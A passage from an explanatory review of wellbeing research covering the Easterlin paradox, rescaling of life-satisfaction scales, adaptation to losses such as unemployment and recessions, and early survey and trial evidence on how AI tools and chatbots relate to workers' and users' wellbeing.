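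Prati and Senik emphasise the result for parents. New parents report slightly lower satisfaction than before, which has long puzzled researchers, since people choose to have children. After the correction, the effect of having a child is positive if the scale stretches and indistinguishable from zero if it shifts. But this depends heavily on the size of the memory bias. At twice the estimated bias, neither corrected effect differs clearly from zero, and at five times both are clearly negative.

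Researchers can also ask people more directly whether their standards have changed. In the American panel, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20% said it was lower and 38% said it was about the same. Only 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. The question may have prompted some of these answers, because it gave the example of someone whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000. The treadmill also predicts that people's idea of the best life will rise. People cannot easily report whether the higher standard made them feel worse or only made them score their lives more strictly.

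Despite these problems, the data needed for the correction are cheap to collect. Prati and Senik recommend that statistical offices ask people every year how satisfied they were a year earlier, and ask at least once how satisfied they were two weeks earlier, to estimate the memory bias. Gallup dropped its question about the past from the World Poll in 2009 but brought it back in 2023.

### A test without memory

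Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for rescaling without asking anyone about the past. If each point on the happiness scale now covers a larger difference in happiness, losing a job should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to, even if it hurts as much as ever. Rising aspirations would not obviously have this effect, because they would lower the satisfaction of people with and without jobs alike.

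Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022 and measured how much each person's score changed in the year of a major event. From a list of 13 events, five had data for the whole period and a clear effect in every full five-year stretch of it:

- unemployment
- death of a partner
- separation
- a new relationship
- moving in with a partner

The effect of unemployment shrank from about −0.6 points to −0.3. The benefit of moving in with a partner also shrank, and the benefit of a new relationship probably did too. The effects of separation and of a partner's death stayed about the same. Averaged across the five events, with more weight on the more precise estimates, the effect was about 35% smaller at the end than in 1991–1995.

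If the events were as good or bad for people as before, one point on the German scale now equals about 1.5 points on the scale of the early 1990s, and an average score of 7.4 would be about 11 on that earlier scale. This means the scale has stretched by roughly 1.6% a year, close to the 2% a year that Prati and Senik's American figures imply. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results give some support for rescaling, although the countries and decades differ.

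A change in how people use the scale should shrink the effects of all events, but the results vary more across events than the average shows. Harrison replies that the estimates for separation and bereavement are imprecise. For the last three years of data, the effect of a partner's death could be anywhere from about 37% smaller to 72% larger than at the start. When Harrison left out people who had already been through an event, the average decline in effects was only about 20%.

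Another possibility is that some events now matter less. Moving in together may be a smaller step than it was in 1991, and a person with savings may find unemployment easier to bear. Harrison adjusted for people's age and for how common each situation was in their region and age group, but the decline remained. Allowing the effects to vary with income did not remove it either, and may have increased it.

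That last result counts against rescaling as an explanation of the Easterlin paradox. If people rate their lives more strictly because they are richer, adjusting for income should have removed at least some of the decline. Harrison concludes that if rescaling is happening, rising material aspirations are probably not driving it. But standards could still rise for everyone in a society at once, and adjusting for income differences between people would not detect that.

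Harrison's method also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because a shift does not change the differences between scores. If the bottom of the German scale had moved down by about four points while the scale stretched, Germans would be no happier than in the 1990s. Harrison therefore treats the corrected level as very uncertain.

### A test from people's decisions

Harrison had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Harrison reasoned that if satisfaction rises while the scale stretches, reported scores should become worse at predicting the decisions people make when they are unhappy, such as leaving a job or a partner. Between 1990 and 2022 the link between scores and these decisions did not weaken, and for some decisions it may have grown stronger.

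Readers of the post questioned whether rescaling must weaken the link. Suppose each extra point of latent satisfaction lowers a person's chance of divorce by one percentage point. If the scale stretches until a reported point is worth 1.5 latent points, each extra reported point lowers the chance by 1.5 percentage points, so the link becomes stronger.

The result changes if the relationship is curved, so that moving from misery to mild discontent reduces the chance of divorce much more than moving from contentment to delight. Rising satisfaction would then move people to the flat part of the curve, where scores predict divorce less well. On such a curve, an upward shift always weakens the link, but a stretch can weaken or strengthen it depending on the curve's shape. An unchanged link is therefore weak evidence against an upward shift and little evidence for or against a stretch.

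Divorce and changing jobs have probably also become easier since 1990, which could have changed the link even if the meaning of the scores stayed the same. Harrison later took the post down, partly because the comments exposed gaps in the method. The post is too weak to outweigh the evidence from life events.

### Are the steps of the scale evenly spaced?

Shifts and stretches both leave the steps of the scale equal in size, but the steps may never have been equal. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that spacing the steps differently could reverse most findings of happiness research.

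Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show how this works with the Easterlin paradox. Americans in the General Social Survey call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Between 1973 and 2006, a doubling of GDP per person was associated with a fall of about 3.7 percentage points in the share who were very happy and about 1.8 points in the share who were not too happy.

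If analysts score the three answers 3, 2 and 1, average happiness falls slightly as the country gets richer, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. But if the gap in feeling between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is larger than the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", the fall in the share of people answering "not too happy" counts for more. Once the lower gap is 2.1 times as large as the upper one, that fall offsets the fall in the share answering "very happy", and beyond that, average happiness rises with GDP.

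Even when Kaiser and Vendrik gave the upper gap no weight, the rise was not statistically significant. By their method, they could not reject the paradox for the United States under any spacing of the three answers. Bond and Lang did find significant reversals, using a model that also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider those reversals speculative because they require people to use the scale very unevenly.

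Experiments suggest that people space the steps on a scale fairly evenly. When Bernard van Praag and his colleagues asked people which ages they would call young, somewhat young, middle-aged, somewhat old and old, the answers divided adult life into five blocks of roughly 15 years each. People who rate their own height on a numbered scale also space their answers evenly. Scales with only three answers, like the American one, seem to do worse than scales with eleven. But these findings concern how people use a scale at a given moment. The steps could be even in both 1959 and 2008, yet each could represent a larger difference in wellbeing in 2008.

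In experiments published in 2025, Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur found that people depart only mildly from even spacing. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 published papers to see how much such departures matter. The direction and statistical significance of effects mostly stayed the same, but their sizes relative to one another often changed. The ratio of β to α, which determines how much of a shared gain or loss disappears from the average, is one such relative size.

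## Do people get used to losses as they do to gains?

Both invented societies in the aspiration model ended up with flat scores because the model assumes that people get used to decline as fast as they get used to progress. If real people adapt to gains but go on minding losses, a flat average would be fairly good news, because it could hide an improvement but not a decline.

### What the accident study found

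Students often meet this question through a single study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners with other local people. Lumen Learning's psychology text *Happiness and Flow* refers to it when it states that people eventually return to their original level of happiness after a lottery win, a divorce, a layoff or the death of a spouse.

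The same study included 29 people paralysed in accidents. They rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 in the comparison group. The gap is equivalent to about 1.7 points on a 0–10 scale, so they had not returned to normal happiness. Their average was above the middle of the scale, which surprised the researchers, and popular accounts seem to have exaggerated this finding into a full recovery. The interviews took place within about a year of the accidents, too early to show how far people eventually recover.

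Nobody had interviewed the accident victims before their accidents. Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008) that outgoing people may be more likely to do things that lead to spinal injuries. If so, the victims were probably happier than average beforehand, and the comparison understates their loss.

The victims also rated their past happiness much higher than the comparison group rated theirs, 4.41 against 3.32. Brickman and his co-authors interpreted this as nostalgia, but rescaling would produce the same pattern, as may have happened in Ukraine. If the victims had lowered their idea of a good life, their real loss was larger than 1.7 points.

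### Losses that fade and losses that last

Clark and his co-authors avoided the problem of the missing "before" by using the German panel. Their data came from about 130,000 yearly interviews with West Germans aged 16 to 60 between 1984 and 2003, with the age limit raised to 80 for widowhood. Over 2,000 people became unemployed and 500 lost a spouse. For each event, they compared a person's life satisfaction in the years afterwards with that person's satisfaction in other years, holding income and health constant. They followed people who became unemployed only while their unemployment lasted.

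The table gives the estimated effects in points on the 0–10 scale.

| Event | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Death of a spouse, men | −1.02 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Death of a spouse, women | −1.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Layoff, men | −0.25 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Layoff, women | −0.14 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
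| Divorce, men | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.56 |
| Divorce, women | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

Losing a spouse had the largest immediate effect, and most of it was gone by the second year. The benefit of marriage disappeared about as quickly. In the aspiration model, λ would be 0.7 or 0.8 for bereavement and close to zero for unemployment among men.

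People may recover slightly less fully from divorce and bereavement than these figures suggest. Men's satisfaction was already 0.25 to 0.49 points lower in each of the four years before a divorce, and women's was about half a point lower in the year before their husband died. Clark and his co-authors include these years in their comparison period, which makes the later years look better. That could explain some of the positive figures in the last column.

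The long-run estimates for unemployment come from very few people, because most find work sooner. The figure for men after five years or more is based on 70 interviews and the figure for women is based on 33, so the women's apparent recovery is uncertain. Lucas and colleagues (2004) used the same German panel with a different statistical method and concluded that adaptation to unemployment is incomplete at best. Clark (2006) also found, using three sets of panel data, that unemployment broadly "starts off bad and stays bad".

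The effect of a layoff, by contrast, was gone by the third year. Clark and his co-authors hold income and current employment constant, so their estimate captures the shock of dismissal but not the effect of any unemployment that follows. People seem to get used to having lost a job but not to being unemployed, possibly because a dismissal happens once, while an unemployed person keeps getting rejected and seeing others leave for work.

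Adaptation to disability seems to fall between adaptation to unemployment and adaptation to bereavement. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found that people who became disabled partially adapted. Prati and Senik suggest that rescaling may help explain this, in which case people's scores recover more than their satisfaction does. Health researchers have long worried about rescaling too. After an illness or treatment, they ask patients to rate their earlier quality of life again, then compare the answer with the rating patients gave at the time, much as Prati and Senik do with national surveys.

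Falls in income also seem to do lasting damage to wellbeing. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) found this for drops in personal income, especially when people fell into poverty. Estimates that average over all income changes can miss the effect, because most changes are small or upward.

### When incomes fall

Using data on 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain, Boyce and colleagues found that losing personal income reduced wellbeing more than gaining the same amount raised it (*Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, 2013).

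A loss should affect wellbeing somewhat more than an equal gain, because each extra pound matters less to people the more they have. If someone earning £30,000 loses £3,000, that money mattered more to them than the next £3,000 would. But the difference remained when Boyce and colleagues allowed for this. Psychologists call it loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Most earlier evidence came from decisions about possible losses, so it was unclear whether losses really feel worse or people only expect them to.

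Boyce and colleagues add that earlier studies may have overestimated how much happier a higher income makes people. If researchers fit a single line through gains and losses, the larger effect of losses makes the line steeper, so gains appear to raise happiness more than they do.

De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, found the same pattern for whole economies in three sets of surveys:

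- the Gallup World Poll in over 150 countries, from 2005 to 2013
- the Eurobarometer in 15 countries, from 1973 to 2013
- an American health survey with about 2.3 million respondents, from 2005 to 2010

In the Gallup data, ladder scores were about 0.3 points lower in a year when GDP per person shrank by 10% than in a year without growth. When it grew by 10%, they were only 0.05 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. De Neve and colleagues estimate that a country needs 2% to 6% growth to make up for the wellbeing lost in a 1% contraction. The 2% estimate comes from the American survey, where the asymmetry was much milder than in the other two surveys.

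Day-to-day emotions followed the same pattern. A 10% contraction was associated with a rise of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of people who had felt a lot of worry the day before, and 3.3 points for stress. Growth had no measurable effect on either. Answers to these questions probably depend less on a changing standard than life ratings do, so the damage is unlikely to come only from people judging their lives by a stricter standard.

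Unemployment explains part of the effect of recessions. When De Neve and colleagues held it constant, the effect of a contraction shrank by about a tenth to a third, depending on the survey. Unemployment also seems to affect far more people than those who lose their jobs. Clark and his co-authors found that men became 0.76 points less satisfied when they became unemployed. If the unemployment rate rose by five percentage points and only the newly unemployed became less satisfied, by that same amount, the national average would fall by less than 0.04 points. In the Gallup data, a rise of that size goes with a fall of about 0.2 points. Much of the difference may come from anxiety among people who still have jobs.

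All these results are correlations, and a recession may coincide with a banking crisis or political turmoil that itself makes people unhappy. But the asymmetry in the Eurobarometer data remained when De Neve and colleagues left out 2007–2009, so it does not depend on that unusual recession alone.

### How recessions could cancel growth

Welsch (2024), in *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe by Welfare Policies and Economic Growth*, describes how this asymmetry could produce the Easterlin paradox. If a recession reduces happiness more than an equally large recovery raises it, GDP can rise over the long run while happiness stays the same, even if aspirations don't rise.

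Suppose that each 1% of growth adds 0.005 points to average happiness and each 1% of contraction removes 0.03, as in the Gallup estimates, and that both changes are permanent. If the economy grows by 2% a year for nine years and then shrinks by 3% in the tenth, the nine good years add 9 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.09 points and the bad year removes the same amount (3 × 0.03 = 0.09).

| Year | GDP per person | Average happiness |
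|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 120 | 6.09 |
| 10 | 116 | 6.00 |
| 19 | 139 | 6.09 |
| 20 | 134 | 6.00 |
| 29 | 161 | 6.09 |
| 30 | 156 | 6.00 |

After thirty years the country is 56% richer and no happier. This result depends heavily on how much a contraction lowers happiness relative to how much growth raises it. If 2% growth were enough to offset a 1% contraction, happiness would rise by 0.18 points per decade, which would be easy to see after thirty years.

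The assumption that the changes are permanent is also a problem. De Neve and colleagues related each year's happiness to the same year's growth, which shows how people feel during a boom or a slump but not how much of the effect remains five years later. If happiness depended only on the current growth rate, it would be flat over many cycles even without any asymmetry, as in the aspiration model.

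Hovi and Laamanen (2021), in *Adaptation and Loss Aversion in the Relationship Between GDP and Subjective Well-Being*, tested how long changes in GDP affect wellbeing. They used Eurobarometer data from more than 30 countries, many with annual observations over three or four decades. Their statistical model allows growth and contraction to have different effects, and allows each effect to grow or fade over the following years. People adapted completely to growth but only partly or not at all to contractions, so the difference between the two effects grew over time.

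Hovi and Laamanen conclude that happiness stays flat because the benefit of growth wears off whether or not there are recessions, so recessions do not explain the paradox. They use "adaptation" to cover both people getting used to their own income and people comparing it with the rising incomes of others, and they do not try to separate the two.

If growth brings no lasting gain and contractions do lasting harm, each recession should leave happiness permanently lower. In the example above, it would fall by 0.27 points in thirty years. But average life satisfaction rose very slightly in the developed countries in Easterlin and O'Connor's data. So either the damage eventually fades, or something else, perhaps better safety nets, made up for it. O'Connor notes that happiness usually recovers along with GDP after a recession, which fits the first possibility better. But Hovi (2020) found that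 living through a recession in youth has long-lasting effects on wellbeing.

### Losses without a date

Researchers using panel data compare the years before an event with the years after it, so they rely on events that can be dated, such as unemployment, bereavement and recessions. When someone's health declines over twenty years, or their town loses its employers one at a time, no single date separates before from after. How people respond to a sudden loss may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond to a slow one.

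The aspiration model gives some idea of how people might adapt to losses. Suppose their circumstances worsen by 3 units in total, either all at once in year 1 or by 0.1 a year for thirty years. Everyone reports a wellbeing of 5 before the loss.

| Year | Sudden loss, people adapt (λ = 0.4) | Slow loss, people adapt (λ = 0.4) | Sudden loss, nobody adapts | Slow loss, nobody adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
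| 1 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If people adapt, the sudden loss causes a deep dip that any survey would detect, while the slow loss lowers the score by at most a quarter of a point. In both cases, the total dissatisfaction over the years equals the size of the loss divided by λ, or 7.5 points. But in the slow case it is spread over so many years that the lower scores could be mistaken for the effect of a change in survey method.

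If people do not adapt to a slow loss, their reported wellbeing falls steadily, and a statistical office could detect the fall within a few years. Whether surveys can detect a slow harm therefore depends heavily on whether people adapt to it, as they tend to after bereavement, or do not, as with unemployment.

Some evidence on slow losses comes from the years before a divorce, since marriages usually fail gradually. The German men's satisfaction was 0.25 points below normal in the fourth year before the divorce, then 0.34, 0.42 and 0.49 points below in the following years, so they did not get used to the deterioration. Women's satisfaction was lowest in the second year before the divorce and back to normal in the year just before it. Clark and his co-authors call these effects anticipation, but they could equally come from living in an unhappy marriage.

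In the same data, people's satisfaction was 0.8 to 0.9 points lower in years when they had major health problems than in years when they had none, a difference about as large as the one for unemployed men. This average combines new illnesses with long-standing ones, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with time, and people may have adapted to some of them.

For whole countries, cuts in welfare benefits are a useful case, since governments usually make them in small steps over decades. Welsch reanalysed Easterlin and O'Connor's data on ten European countries from 1981–82 to 2017–18, which include a 0–100 index of how generous unemployment insurance, pensions and sick pay are. Happiness rose where benefits became more generous and fell where they became less so. Easterlin and O'Connor had found that each point on the index went with 0.051 points of life satisfaction on a 1–10 scale, so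 the 9.3-point fall in the country with the deepest cuts implies a loss of almost half a point.

Welsch noticed that the change in a country's happiness depended strongly on its starting level. Spain, Italy and France had low scores in the early 1980s and gained the most, while Denmark and Sweden had high scores and declined. The starting level alone accounts for 90% of the variation in trends, although part of this may be chance, because a country whose first survey happened to come out too high will appear to decline later. Once Welsch controlled for the starting level, the effect of benefits shrank to 0.017 points and was only marginally significant. The deepest cuts would then have lowered happiness by 0.16 points.

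Even the larger estimate is a fall of only 0.013 points a year, and the smaller one is 0.004. A statistical office comparing two surveys of 1,000 people would need them to be 13 years apart to detect the larger fall and almost 40 years apart to detect the smaller one. So there is some sign that people do not fully adapt to a slow loss of this kind, but one country's surveys could easily fail to show it in time to act.

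Surveys can detect a harm even if nobody recognises its cause. For example, someone made tired by polluted air may report lower satisfaction and blame their job. But a harm that has not yet changed how people feel or what they think of their lives, such as a higher risk of disease in twenty years, cannot affect their answers. In the ten European countries, neither exposure to fine particles in the air nor trust in other people was significantly related to long-run changes in happiness, but a moderate effect could go undetected in so small a sample.

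The table shows how far people's wellbeing scores return to their earlier level after each change. It covers gains as well as losses because the extent to which people adapt to them overlaps much more than loss aversion would suggest. For instance, the benefits of marriage fade, while those of a lottery win last.

| Change | How far people adapt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Fully, by the third year | German panel |
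| Death of a spouse | Fully, mostly within two years | German panel |
| Divorce | Fully, after a fall in the years before it | German panel |
| Layoff, apart from lost income and time out of work | Fully, by the third year | German panel |
| Growth in national income | Fully, though critics of the paradox find a small lasting gain | European surveys over three or four decades |
| Disability | Partly, and rescaling may exaggerate the recovery | Oswald and Powdthavee |
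| Unemployment, women | Perhaps partly, after four years | German panel, very few long-term cases |
| Unemployment, men | Hardly at all | German panel |
| Loss of income, especially into poverty | Little, with long-lasting effects | Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi |
| Contraction of the national economy | Partly at best | European surveys over three or four decades |
| Lottery win | Hardly at all, 5 to 22 years later | Swedish lottery players |
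| Gradual cuts in welfare benefits | Probably not fully | Ten European countries over 36 years |

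## What do wellbeing data show about AI so far?

The longest study of AI and wellbeing covers two decades, but its data end in 2020, before chatbots reached the public. Research on newer tools consists of one-off surveys and trials that lasted a month. So there is some evidence on how people respond to a chatbot in the first weeks and on how workers who use AI differ from workers who don't, but very little on whether any effect lasts for years.

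### Workers whose jobs involve AI

Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used interviews from 2000 to 2020 in the German panel that Clark and his co-authors had used to study unemployment and bereavement. They measured each worker's exposure to AI by their first occupation, so someone who moved into a computing job in 2018 because their career was going well doesn't count as more exposed. They then compared changes in wellbeing between more exposed workers and the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before AI became widely available, so a gap that opened later would suggest that AI had an effect.

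They found no sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, a trade-press summary, reports that the health gains were mainly among workers without a college degree.

The labour research institute IZA reported that, in an earlier version of the same study, exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives than other workers since 2015, when AI use picked up. The two versions used the same panel but had different results, so the effect is either small or depends on choices the researchers made in the analysis.

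This kind of comparison is less distorted than national averages if Germans in general have become stricter about what deserves a 7, as Harrison's results suggest, because that change would hardly affect the gap between the two groups. But the comparison also leaves out any effect AI had on both groups equally, for instance through social media.

Three other studies compare workers with each other rather than with their own past. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a Finnish survey of employees. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that the US Census Bureau ran in March 2026. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* covers employees in 27 European countries. All three adjust for differences between workers, such as age and education.

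| Study | Workers | What counts as AI | Satisfaction | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson and colleagues | 5,742 in Finland, 2023 | Using AI in one's own job | Job satisfaction 0.05 points higher on a 1–5 scale, not distinguishable from zero | Higher work engagement (about 0.12 standard deviations) |
| Bather and colleagues | 6,238 in the United States, 2026 | Number of work tasks done with AI, out of 11 | Life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation more tasks | Loneliness 13% more common; no clear link with distress |
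| *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* | Over 8,000 in the EU | AI systems, algorithms that allocate work, automated tracking | Life satisfaction slightly lower | Financial security slightly lower |

The three results differ in direction, possibly because the studies define AI differently. The American workers counted tasks in which they had used AI themselves. The European measure includes software that assigns people work or monitors them, which they rarely choose.

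The American result is the hardest to interpret. Workers who used AI rated their lives at 7.1 on average, against 6.7 for those who didn't. But users were also more likely to be married, and 42% of them lived in households earning $150,000 or more, compared with 17% of non-users. The link between AI use and life satisfaction remained after Bather and colleagues adjusted for income, marriage, occupation and working from home, but it could still exist because satisfied people are quicker to try new tools.

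Loneliness was about as common among AI users as among non-users (28% and 25%, a difference that chance could explain). Married people and those with high incomes were less lonely in this survey, so users should have been less lonely than non-users. AI use is linked to loneliness only after adjusting for differences such as marriage and income. If this link is real, AI users are both more satisfied and lonelier, and a statistical office that asked only about life satisfaction would miss the loneliness.

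In Finland, only 9% of employees used AI in their jobs in 2023, and 71% said their workplace didn't use it at all. With so few users, Bryson and colleagues could have missed an effect on job satisfaction as large as a sixth of a standard deviation. The share of workers who feared being replaced by technology was about the same in 2018 (7.9%) and 2023 (7.8%), but the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to online responses, which could hide a small change. In 2023, 15.5% of employees who used AI feared being replaced, compared with 5.4% of those in workplaces without it.

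### Four weeks with a chatbot

Controlled trials avoid the problem that satisfied people may choose to use AI, because researchers decide who gets which chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two such trials with British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

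Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal calculations. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version and to a topic, either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
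|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | Fell from +11 in the first session to +4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero | Stable |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Faded |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured before and after the month |
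| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero | Measured before and after the month |

People got used to the warm chatbot quickly. The gap between how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank by 62% in a month, because they tired of the warm ones and grew to like the cold ones more than they had at first. At that pace, the gap would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

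Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health over the month, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. However, people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

To judge whether emotional conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared people who had talked to a chatbot daily with the 1,506 people in their second trial, who had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Those who had discussed politics daily were doing better than the second-trial group, and those who had discussed emotional matters were doing about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations take time away from something more beneficial but do no direct damage. This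 comparison is weaker than the others because they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. Neither trial included a group that had no contact with a chatbot, so the trials are better evidence about the differences between kinds of chatbot than about the effects of using one at all.

Wellbeing scores stayed flat while people's attachment to the chatbot changed. About 23% of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, though this estimate barely passes a lenient statistical test. If such attachment gradually replaced friendships, the effect on wellbeing might take years to appear.

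A third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

### Do users stop appreciating better AI?

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, argue that people get used to each improvement in AI so quickly that their satisfaction falls further and further behind what the technology can do. They express this in two formulas:

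- satisfaction = *k* × log(capability) + *b*
- reference point next year = reference point this year + γ × (capability − reference point)

where *k* and *b* are constants and γ is the speed at which people get used to new capabilities. The second formula is the aspiration model described earlier, with AI capability in place of living standards.

In the first formula, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction, so if AI kept doubling in capability at a steady pace, satisfaction would rise in a straight line. This is diminishing returns without adaptation. In the second, people adapt, so steady progress leaves their satisfaction flat if they judge capability by the number of doublings. Ganuthula and colleagues treat the formulas as parts of one theory, but long-run data on users could support one and contradict the other.

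The paper presents no wellbeing data on AI, and it acknowledges this. All five of its satisfaction graphs show hypothetical curves. Its evidence comes from other researchers, and little of it bears directly on the claim. One study found that people used ChatGPT less after eight months, but people can use a tool less without liking it less. Another found that users preferred the older GPT-3.5 with their original requests to GPT-4 with reworded requests, but that comparison changed both the model and the wording.

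The British trial measured how users' opinions changed, though only over a month. People lost interest in the chatbot's charm but still found it about as helpful as before, except in emotional conversations, where ratings of helpfulness fell. So people may adapt quickly to a chatbot's novelty and friendliness but much more slowly to its usefulness.

### What users would pay to keep AI

A useful tool can benefit people without noticeably changing how they rate their lives. Economists can try to value it by asking users how much money they would accept to give it up for a month or a year.

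Suppose someone who earns $50,000 a year would want $1,000 to go without AI for a year. Having AI is then like a 2% raise for them. At Oparina and colleagues' figure of 0.3 points per doubling of income, a 2% raise adds less than 0.01 points to a person's happiness. Even if every adult in a country gained that much, no national survey would detect it.

But the amounts people name may also overstate the benefit, partly because of loss aversion. The participants who missed their chatbot more while liking it less might ask for more money each month to give it up, even though they were getting less out of it. And an office worker might want a large sum to be the only one in her department without AI, yet be no worse off if all her colleagues gave it up too. In that case, the money would mostly compensate her for falling behind them.

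### What national averages can show

American happiness was falling long before chatbots became common. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* shows that since the early 1990s the share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown and the share who are "very happy" has shrunk. She links the fall to growing loneliness and to income gains that went mostly to the top. Americans spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of that decline came before the pandemic. The share of unhappy people has risen especially sharply in recent years, but the pandemic, a surge in prices and the first widely used chatbots all came in the same period, and a national average can't separate their effects.

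The effect of AI may also be too small to detect. In the March 2026 survey, employed Americans rated their life satisfaction at 6.9 on average. About half of workers use AI, and roughly six in ten adults have a job. Even if AI caused the whole 0.4-point gap between workers who use it and those who don't, which is almost certainly too generous an assumption, it would have raised the average for all adults by only about 0.12 points. That is within the margin of error for the difference between two surveys of 1,000 people.

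The 2026 World Happiness Report describes a fall in young people's happiness in four English-speaking countries, which is also hard to interpret. Chatbots were available to the public for only the last few of the roughly fifteen years compared. If they were the main cause, it would also be hard to explain why young people became happier in most other countries, where they could use many of the same tools.

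The answer also depends on what counts as AI. In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of wellbeing researchers, asked its members whether advances in AI since 2000 had on the whole improved human wellbeing. Of the 26 who answered, 17 neither agreed nor disagreed, 5 disagreed and 4 agreed (Barrington-Leigh, Frijters and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*). Most respondents counted older machine learning as AI, including the systems that choose what people see on social media. By that definition AI could have contributed to the falls in wellbeing among young people, though the evidence that social media helped cause them is mixed.

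Panel members who saw benefits mentioned drug discovery, medical diagnosis, personalised education and productivity. Those who saw harm mentioned fraud, surveillance, propaganda and the mental health of young people. Three of them argued that consumer convenience matters little for wellbeing compared with the quality of people's relationships, so AI's effect on society would outweigh its convenience. The panel was less divided about policy. Fourteen agreed that strong government regulation of AI is critical for future wellbeing, 8 were neutral and 4 disagreed, though many doubted that regulation was feasible. These answers are informed opinions, and most of the panel declined to judge AI's past effects.

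### Stevenson on a world without work

Stevenson writes mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people in intellectual tasks generally. She asks whether the income from AGI would make people happier and where they would find meaning if they no longer had to work.

She is optimistic about income, provided that people share the gains. Her earlier work with Wolfers implies that a dollar adds more to a poor person's satisfaction than to a rich person's, so average satisfaction rises most when the gains are spread widely. In the earlier example with ten people, growth that everyone shares raises average satisfaction about three times as much as growth that goes entirely to one person, even when nobody compares themselves with anyone else.

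How much happier AGI could make people depends on who is right about the Easterlin paradox. If AGI made everyone eight times richer, their incomes would double three times. The figure for individuals implies that this would raise happiness by 0.9 points, and the estimates of Easterlin's critics imply about 0.7. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates imply only 0.2 to 0.4, even though most countries have never become that much richer within a century.

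Money matters less for people's sense of purpose than for their life satisfaction. In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took religion into account. In 2024, Japan's government began asking people how strongly they feel *ikigai*, a sense that life is worth living, on a scale from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more of it, but the link was much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community mattered more than income.

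So people in a country could become richer and more satisfied with their lives while feeling less purpose. Fewer countries measure purpose than life satisfaction, so this loss would be easy to overlook.

People can lose paid work without losing their sense of purpose. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. Unemployed German men, by contrast, stayed much less satisfied for years, even with income held constant. Since retirement is a respected role and unemployment is not, this contrast suggests that the harm depends partly on how a society views people without jobs. Stevenson therefore wants more recognition for roles such as caregiver, volunteer and neighbour.

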